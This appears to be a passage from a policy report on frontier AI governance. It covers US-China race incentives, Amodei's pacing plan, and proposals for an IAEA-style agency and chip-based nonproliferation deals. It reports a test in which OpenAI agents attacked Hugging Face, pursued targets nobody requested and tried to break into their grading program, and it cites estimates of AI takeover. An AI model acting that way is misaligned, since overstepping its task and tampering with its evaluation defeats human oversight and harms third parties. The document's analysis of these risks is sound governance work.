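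A leader who trusts his own side will see the figures differently. If he puts the risk from his own developers at 2% and the risk from the rival's at 20%, stopping alone would reduce the total only from 21.6% to 20%, which hardly justifies losing the lead. An agreement would still be far better, but he may think that winning the race would also let him stop the rival. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reasons similarly. He told CNBC that foreign AI models, most of them Chinese, were dangerous, and that the best defence was for American developers to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

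### The people who build it

In July 2026, AI developers asked for government help with pacing tools in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons.

Amodei thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He was also concerned about an incident in which, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over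 much of the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

He did not ask for a halt. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
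- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first of these steps alone. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

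*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would protect the public from misuse of the newest models but would do little about a model that escapes during a test. In October a group of scientists also wrote a letter asking for an international oversight body.

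These warnings have had some effect inside one company. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He calls this delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a reactor's chain reaction from running away. Google, meanwhile, has released four frontier models since mid-October.

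Even Amodei's support for restraint depends on what the rival does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China while the United States seeks a safety agreement with it. He is therefore offering China cooperation on preventing loss of control while asking it to accept second place. The most prominent supporter of slowing down thus holds two of the three fears at once.

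### Doubts about the warnings

Some experts do not share the alarm. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, blames engineering failures. If he is right about incidents like the Hugging Face attack, the remedy is better-built test systems and more careful companies, which a government can demand at home without a treaty. The cause of this year's attacks therefore matters a good deal for international agreement, although the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it irrelevant whether they came from an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, since the safety problem is real either way.

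LeCun's explanation does not make fear unreasonable. Many of the nuclear accidents that worried Cold War governments were engineering failures too, such as faulty warning systems and bombers that crashed with their bombs aboard. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can fix such failures faster than AI systems become more dangerous.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks regulating frontier companies would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. A leading company also loses less from a delay if everyone else has to delay too.

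These are good reasons not to let the companies design the rules, but they have little bearing on whether the danger is real. Karpf himself agrees that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes. A company that delays its own training while competitors continue also puts itself at a disadvantage, which is some evidence that it means what it says, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the six weeks it would have needed anyway. An agreement can still be useful when the parties are self-interested. The countries that exported nuclear technology had commercial reasons to want common rules, and those rules were useful.

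The effect of the builders' fear is less clear. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of agreeing on international control. They refused, and decided to investigate Bohr in case he leaked secrets to Moscow. The first American-Soviet agreements came 19 years later, after the leaders had become afraid themselves. Today's company heads have more power than Bohr did, because they can delay a training run on their own authority, but they cannot bind their competitors, let alone China.

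### The people who govern

Many governments say they are worried about AI. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that in one week of September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, the UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. But almost every frontier developer is American or Chinese, so the fears of the US and Chinese governments matter most.

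President Trump used the same UN meeting to reject any international scheme for governing AI. He has also spoken against "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports, while conceding that the technology has some bad elements and needs watching. His position softened a little in November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the price of destroying trillions of dollars of value. He then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd reports. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.)

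At home, Trump has chosen self-regulation. At the end of September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called morally binding. iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities through strong internal controls and to work with outside auditors. The internal teams and auditors are to be in place by the end of 2026, and an independent board that will judge compliance is to meet by 31 January 2027. If the accord works, it could give governments people inside the companies who know what is being built, which any later agreement would need. But it does not limit what the companies build, and Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control.

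Beijing's public statements give more weight to safety but show no more support for a slowdown. Many Chinese and American experts have similar concerns about where AI is heading, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Chinese government puts AI under the same foreign ministry department that handles nuclear weapons. But it also insists that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, The Straits Times reports in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That description is largely accurate, since Amodei does want to keep chips from China.

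### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In May they agreed their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, which Beijing confirmed to the South China Morning Post (2026). In September they added a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, and the White House promised a first exchange by November under the dialogue's new name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries could jointly prevent misuse of AI, and AI "must be kept under human control".

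Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military operations. VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin did sign a joint declaration on nuclear weapons that same day, which said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans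 must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on training, a pause, or inspection of its data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent stressed that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and promised tighter chip restrictions in the same interview.

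Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, which limits what the parties may have or do. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to start a war. She puts the dialogue and the channel in this category because they restrain neither country's AI, do not change the balance of power, and include no verification or enforcement.

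By this distinction, the hotline of June 1963 was a confidence-building measure and the test ban of August was arms control. On AI, Washington and Beijing have roughly reached the confidence-building stage. The short interval in 1963 is a slightly misleading guide to what comes next, because negotiators had already been working on a test ban for five years, and nobody has done comparable work on a limit for AI.

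The incident channel also has gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes covering three kinds of incident: an autonomous system malfunctions, criminals or other non-state groups steal and spread model weights, or a compromised AI attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. These address fears of spread and loss of control, but not the AI race.

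A crisis channel between governments helps only if both sides are willing to use it. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. After an AI-driven attack, a government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have therefore suggested agreeing on some rules in advance. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start a cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

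Small measures can still last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the United States and China have kept up risk dialogues when the meetings were regular, the scope was narrow, and both sides got something practical out of them. The present dialogue could meet all three conditions without addressing the size of training runs.

### Seen dangers and forecast ones

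By 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev already had proof that nuclear weapons worked. Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and tests had shown what larger ones could do. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. At least eight countries have carried out 2,056 nuclear tests in all, according to New Kontinent.

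The worst AI outcomes are forecasts. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. But he says there is no quantitative model behind such a number, and no set of similar past events to compare it with. Someone else could say 10% or 90%, and either figure would also be a subjective opinion.

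Full nuclear war was a forecast too, but the uncertainty was about whether leaders would start one. With AI, experts also disagree about whether a system would try to take control and whether it could succeed. This makes it harder for rival governments to reach an agreement. Kennedy could assume that Khrushchev knew what a hydrogen bomb does, and that Khrushchev knew that Kennedy knew. An American president who comes to fear AI cannot assume that Xi sees the same danger, and may suspect that Chinese warnings are meant to slow the United States down.

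Defenders of the restraint claim can reply that the Cuban missile crisis led to restraint without a nuclear attack on a city, and that AI may produce a similar near miss. The Hugging Face attack is the closest candidate so far. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. The attack changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. It is less likely to have prompted the talks between Washington and Beijing, since the two governments had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the attack.

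A worse incident might also frighten heads of government, but which fear it strengthened would depend on whose model was involved. If an American company's agents caused the damage, Washington might seek limits on AI. If a Chinese open-weight model caused it, officials who already call such models dangerous could take it as proof that the United States has to stay ahead.

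## Proposals for an international agency modelled on the IAEA

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither lets foreign inspectors into its developers' data centres. Under many proposals, an international agency, usually one modelled on the IAEA, would inspect these data centres.

The present debate began in spring 2023, when OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Their agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released a model. Individual countries would still decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning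 a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The OpenAI proposal took up about a paragraph of a blog post and left open who would join and what would happen to a country that refused to cooperate. Researchers have since answered these questions in very different ways. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, who found seven models of international AI institution in the literature. The IAEA was a recurring example of one of these, an institution that enforces standards or restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment expected a patchwork of institutions rather than a single body that did everything.

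### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with three tasks modelled on the IAEA's. It would develop safety standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect the projects that train it, and promote research while sharing the benefits.

The agency would build on national regulators. Each member country would require its companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, explain how they protect the model from theft, report large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. These duties could become stricter over time; for example, companies might eventually need approval for a training run, as they do for a rocket launch. The agency would make the national rules consistent and check that countries apply them, so that no country could attract developers by being lax.

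Belfield expects it to grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the generation of models due in 2025.
2. The institutes form a network, share data and agree on the best testing methods.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to turn those methods into common safeguards, including thresholds of unacceptable risk.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by comparing what companies promised with what they did, and later through remote checks on their chips.
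5. Inspectors make trial visits to the largest data centres.

The plan has roughly reached its second phase. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test frontier models, and the institutes have formed a network. In Seoul in 2024, governments said they would work on risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris. That summit ended in February 2025 without setting any thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. By then, President Trump had revoked the American order that made companies report their largest training runs, one of the national rules Belfield hoped to build on.

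Common safeguards require some agreement about what is dangerous. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a comment for the think tank Chatham House, argued that this agreement did not exist. It said that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, but that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from people AI was already harming.

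Belfield replies that testing produces the missing evidence. Governments don't have to agree on the danger before the first phase, because its purpose is to find out how much a given model helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Later developments support his reply on cyberattacks, since OpenAI now puts its newest models in its highest risk category. They support it less on loss of control, because a test can show that a model misbehaved in a laboratory without settling whether a later model could take over.

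The history also supports Belfield more than Afina and Lewis suggest. They name fear of nuclear war as a key motive for founding the IAEA, but Röhrlich's account includes several others. The agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Governments can evidently found an agency while they still disagree about how much it should restrict them.

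Sharing the benefits of AI would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join the agency. Krawec suggests studying the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, through which members get nuclear technology, materials and training as long as they meet their safeguards obligations. But sharing a technology makes it harder to limit its spread, as India showed when it used a Canadian reactor for its first nuclear explosive. An AI agency could limit this risk by letting members use models on somebody else's servers without giving them the weights.

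### Certifying countries instead of inspecting projects

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation, which Belfield considers the closest alternative to his own plan. Their organisation would certify countries and other jurisdictions, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres directly.

This approach is modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and combating money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits whether a country's aviation authority has the laws, staff and records to check airlines' engines, rather than checking the engines itself. An AI agency would similarly audit whether a country's regulator can find large training runs and stop unsafe ones.

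Members would refuse to import goods that uncertified countries had made with the help of AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The IAEA has no such penalty built in. The trade penalty would be most effective against small countries, because refusing everything that China makes with the help of AI would also be very expensive for the importers.

This design exposes fewer secrets, since a company deals only with its own government's inspectors. It also works well against negligence, as aviation audits do, but is much weaker against a government that wants to cheat. If Beijing's inspectors certified a secret project run by Beijing, an audit of their procedures might find nothing wrong, and Washington would still have to trust the certificate. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, partly because they expected military agreements to be slow and difficult.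 They hoped civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for such agreements.

Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum. An agency could certify most countries and send its own inspectors only to the few that have very large data centres.

### Bodies with the power to stop a training run

Some proposals would let an international AI body decide whether development may proceed, whereas the IAEA does not decide whether a country may build a power station. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and adds one of its own. Under its proposal, once a compute threshold is passed, a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company practices, and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

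*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, with governments tracking chips to verify the ban. To slow the algorithmic progress that would make this limit less effective, the treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Nuclear inspection offers no good model for enforcing that restriction. A few people developing a new algorithm look like any other software team, so they are much harder to identify than a centrifuge hall.

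The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, explains that the draft would begin as an agreement between the United States and China, with other countries joining later. An executive council could change the agreement and independently verify compliance. *Article III* of a related draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, creates an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the body that polices the chemical weapons ban: a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat.

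| Proposal | What it would check | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | Companies and data centres | Inspecting and reporting |
| Trager and colleagues' organisation | National regulators | Refusing a certificate, which members back with trade restrictions |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Models, security and company practices above a threshold | Pausing development |
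| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Chips, training runs and some research | Banning larger runs |

The most ambitious proposal would leave only one project to monitor. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes the "island" proposed by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. A joint international laboratory would do the most dangerous research in a highly secure facility, and everyone else would have to stop doing it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* notes that such a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. It concludes that it is too early to say whether a monopoly, a nonproliferation regime or a verification system is the most feasible.

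Demand for some kind of agency has grown in the past few months. About 400 scientists signed the October letter asking for an international oversight body. In November, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

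*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" that could not verify models' capabilities would copy the nuclear agency's structure without the knowledge it depends on. Unlike limits on what a model can do, some rules about how companies develop models can be checked without knowing what the model is capable of. If companies had to wait 14 days before letting a new model work on its successor, as Anthropic now does, an auditor could check dates and access logs. However, a company could follow every step and still produce something dangerous.

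### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

Every year the IAEA evaluates each country's nuclear programme by comparing what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and information from other sources, such as news articles, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because of this cross-checking, since a false report has to agree with evidence the country does not control to go undetected.

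Many of the 24 tools in her analysis depend on measuring nuclear material. Swabs for uranium particles and radiation detectors, for example, have no obvious equivalent in a data centre. Others don't involve radioactivity at all. Krawec considers how hard each tool would be to build, how much international cooperation it would need, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

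| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a country owes | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and audit results | Medium |
| Itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware at a data centre | Low |

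The IAEA's database searches the web for keywords related to the nuclear fuel cycle, adds new items twice a day, and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could set up something similar for AI without permission from any government or company. Epoch AI's database of data centres already does part of this.

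Voluntary reports depend more on goodwill. Countries sometimes tell the IAEA about uranium exports or shipping routes that they have no duty to declare, or report monthly when the rules require only annual reports. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec thinks they might disclose more if it helped them avoid stricter laws.

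Hardware lists have a low rating because no central body has the power to demand them, although listing chips is not especially difficult. The rating would rise if governments created an agency with that power. The two tools that could start right away are the weakest against a determined cheat, because they depend on what developers publish or choose to reveal.

### One data centre, from declaration to response

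Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run of 10^26 FLOP or more, and an agency like Belfield's checks compliance. A company in a member country has a 40,000-chip data centre that draws about 56 MW.

| Step | Who acts | What the agency can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The company and its government | Demand a complete list and compare it with other records |
| Inspection | The agency | Count and examine whatever the treaty lets it see |
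| Finding | The agency's board | Declare that it cannot verify compliance |
| Referral | The agency's board | Report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency's own power ends here |
| Response | Other governments | Nothing except keep reporting |

Baker and colleagues take from the IAEA the distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. A company might declare a site, the serial numbers of its 40,000 chips and the training runs it plans, all of them below the limit. The list of chips is correct if they are where the company says they are, and complete if the company has no others. Inspectors cannot check completeness by visiting the site, so they also need sales records, satellite images and intelligence.

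Inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. The operator cannot show them 12 of the chips, so the inspectors count the whole site and find that 8,000 are missing. Those chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a year.

Afina and Lewis doubt that inspections could get even this far, because AI is essentially software and lacks the measurable traces of nuclear material. Belfield replies that training needs physical equipment. That reply holds for the missing chips, which the inspectors noticed without looking at any software. The objection is stronger once inspectors need to find out how the chips were used. If the chips turn up in a warehouse six months later, inspectors cannot swab them for evidence of training, as IAEA inspectors swabbed for uranium in Iran, and the finished weights may be on a portable drive in another country.

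Companies also worry that inspections will expose their trade secrets. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. He would have inspectors visit only the largest clusters of chips and check only a random selection of the chips for tampering with the monitoring features. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements that Wasil co-wrote, says that every AI agreement would have to balance transparency and privacy.

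Counting a company's chips reveals little secret information, but explaining why some are missing might reveal much more. For example, the company might have sold them for a military project that the treaty allows but the government refuses to discuss. Inspectors would then be unable to tell a permitted secret project from a violation, however carefully the inspection was designed.

The operator says the chips were faulty and were scrapped, but has no records, and the government refuses access to the warehouse. The agency's board must now decide how to classify the case. The IAEA's board consists of 35 member governments, so its findings are partly political. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that an AI agreement could give the leading AI nations permanent seats or extra votes. This would make it easier for the United States and China to join, but would also let each help judge its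 own compliance.

If the board finds it cannot verify compliance, it can report the country to the Security Council. Wasil stresses that the IAEA can inspect, evaluate evidence and make recommendations, but cannot intervene or punish. More intrusive inspections would not give it those powers. Unlike the IAEA, the chemical weapons agency can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice. When that agency found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

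Enforcement would depend on where the data centre is. If it were in a small country without powerful allies, the Security Council could impose sanctions, as it did on Iran. If it were in the United States or China, the host government could veto them. The IAEA mostly avoids this problem because the five countries with a veto are also the five that the nonproliferation treaty exempts from compulsory inspections. An AI agency could not avoid it in its most important cases, since all ten developers within a year of the frontier are American or Chinese.

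Brundage thinks the bombing of Iran shows that an agency would not be enough. He still favours one, because nearly everyone wants to stop AI from going out of control or making biological weapons easy to build, and common minimum rules would ease some of the pressure on competitors. But he points out that an agency cannot tell governments what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules, or about a danger the rules don't cover.

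Governments may also have too little time to respond. After Iran's secret sites were exposed, the Security Council took more than four years to impose its first sanctions. The missing chips need one year, so if they disappeared just after an inspection and the next one came six months later, governments would have six months left to agree on a response.

Brundage adds that some violations would be much harder to detect than missing chips. A company might switch off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research. He hopes AI auditors could eventually help detect such violations. But if the best AI auditors came from the companies under inspection, those companies' rivals would have reason to distrust the results.

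### Enforcement between two equals

These objections assume that an authority above the parties has to punish violations. The treaties that limited American and Soviet, and later Russian, weapons worked without one. If Russia had deployed more missiles than New START allowed, the United States could have left the treaty and deployed more of its own. The threat was credible because both sides had the means to carry it out.

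An AI agency could support the same arrangement. If it reported that 8,000 chips were missing in China, the United States could resume training without the Security Council's permission. This works only if both governments prefer mutual limits to a race, and if the one that keeps its word can catch up after the other cheats. At the present speed of progress, a one-year lead might be too large to close, so the agency would have to detect violations early.

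An international AI agency would also help by publishing its findings. Wasil values the IAEA mainly as a source of information that other countries trust. In Iran's case, that information helped produce sanctions, negotiations and eventually the 2015 nuclear agreement. He thinks the United States' later withdrawal shows that compliance depends on politics, but he doesn't think this rules out a useful agreement on AI. Such an agreement might last 10, 30 or 50 years, and its purpose would be to give researchers time to learn how to build advanced systems safely.

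### Who would join, and how soon

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into existence in July 1957. On the same schedule, the AI agency that OpenAI's founders proposed in May 2023 would open in January 2027. The United States and China are not yet negotiating such an agency.

The date an agency is founded also matters less than the date its inspectors gain full powers, as Belfield's own history shows. The IAEA's standard agreement on inspections dates only from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the agency opened. Belfield therefore treats data-centre inspections as a distant goal and argues that the early phases are useful on their own. That is true of testing and sharing information, but harder to accept for a compute threshold, because better algorithms could make one agreed at the founding obsolete several times over before inspectors had full powers.

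In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, the nonproliferation scholars Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) also warn that frontier AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules for them. Starting with tools that need nobody's consent, such as Krawec's public database, would reduce this delay.

China's membership is the other difficulty. Belfield thinks his agency would most likely consist of American allies, because of general hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fears that China would use the agency for espionage. On the September 2026 figures, an agency without China would cover six of the ten leading developers and miss the four whose open-weight models spread frontier capabilities fastest. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, although its relations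 with the United States were at least as bad as China's are now.

MIRI's plan starts with the two countries that matter most, but needs far more political will. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but concede that the will to do so does not exist. Even Belfield's smaller club would currently lack its most important member, the United States, because Trump opposes international schemes.

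### The premises an agency depends on

An international agency is best suited to monitoring. It depends on being able to count chips and see data centres, but it also needs governments to let inspectors in, which the hardware cannot guarantee. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the same point about the IAEA, which relies on the consent of its member states.

An agency can do a little to limit the spread of frontier AI. Brundage would have inspectors check that nobody is carrying model weights out of a data centre on a thumb drive. But only governments can refuse chips to a country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the IAEA does not run nuclear export controls, and that controls on compute would likewise depend on states acting together outside the agency's mandate.

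Restraint would be an agency's hardest task and the one it had the fewest means to carry out. If American and Chinese leaders feared an unlimited race enough to want a ceiling, inspectors could reassure each side that the other was complying. Without that fear, the two governments would probably accept an agency only if it could not interfere with their own plans, much as the nuclear-weapon states still choose which of their civilian plants the IAEA may inspect.

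## Proposals modelled on the nonproliferation treaty

The NPT gives the nuclear-weapon states different duties from its other members, so they can choose which of their plants the IAEA inspects. Several proposals for AI copy this division between leaders and followers, usually with advanced chips in place of enriched uranium. Others would bind the leaders too, but the NPT is much less useful as a guide to doing that.

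### The bargain

Under the NPT, most states give up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks from the five that keep theirs.

The promised help did arrive, though some of it was risky. During the 1960s and 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied almost 60 states with research reactors that ran on weapon-grade uranium. The disarmament promise has been worth less. Article VI of the treaty sets no deadline for the negotiations and no number of warheads. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must also conclude those negotiations, but it gave no timetable either. By then the states without weapons had given up their best means of pressure, the threat to let the treaty lapse. It was originally due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

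Article III of the treaty also allows parties to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply. Most proposals for an AI version of the treaty start from this rule.

| Part of the bargain | NPT | Typical AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the technology | Five nuclear-weapon states | The United States and its chip-making allies |
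| Who accepts conditions | All other parties | States that want to import advanced chips |
| Who checks | The IAEA | An international AI agency |
| What followers gain | Peaceful nuclear technology | Chips, or a share of AI's benefits |
| What outsiders lose | Nuclear imports | Advanced chips |
| What leaders promise | To negotiate disarmament | To regulate their own developers |

### Chips for states that meet the standard

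Belfield calls his version the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that his proposed International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A state that later complied could start buying. He would build the agreement on the existing export controls in four phases:

1. Governments set up a registry of advanced chips. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
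2. Sellers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features. A chip might slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a signed permit, or refuse to start a large training run until several parties approve it.
4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency.

The agreement would need only a few active members, since the companies at the chokepoints are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave most trade unrestricted, as Belfield estimates that it would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

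Importers would join to get chips, and they would have to stay in to replace them, because chips go out of date within a few years. Exporters would join partly to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules. A dangerous model trained there could harm everyone else, and developers there would undercut companies in countries with stricter rules.

Belfield expects complaints that the agreement is unfair, perhaps from the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but lacked effective rules for frontier AI when he wrote. His design is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because any country that met the agency's standards could buy enough chips to train its own frontier models, though few could afford to. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and doesn't let any other country join them, however well it behaves.

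Belfield also considered chip smuggling relatively small and insignificant in 2024, but that view is harder to believe now. *5G CATS* (2026) cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under 90 days if someone could gather them. In October 2026, American police arrested the owner of a California server business, whom prosecutors accuse of routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators pieced such cases together from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards. This is a good argument for Belfield's registry, but it also shows that much of his first three phases would have to work before the fourth could.

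China is the larger problem. The NPT recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state in 1968, although it did not join until 1992. The Secure Chips Agreement would treat China as an importer that has to qualify, even though four of the ten leading AI developers are Chinese. Belfield replies that this would still be an improvement for China, because the export controls offered no way to earn access to advanced chips. That argument has weakened since 2024. The United States has licensed some advanced chips for China without any conditions on safety, and China has restricted their import to protect its own chip industry, so access to them is now a weaker reward.

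Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published in 2024, takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Hatz lists its three commitments: members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs such as chips from states that don't join. The second commitment gives countries with no prospect of training a frontier model a better reason to join than the right to buy chips they cannot afford. The plan still depends on a club of advanced states, and Hatz notes that critics have accused both such clubs and the nuclear regime of dividing countries into ranks.

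### Keeping AI from rogue actors

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, has the narrower aim of keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors such as terrorists. Governments would track chips, protect model weights from theft, and have developers build in technical barriers to misuse.

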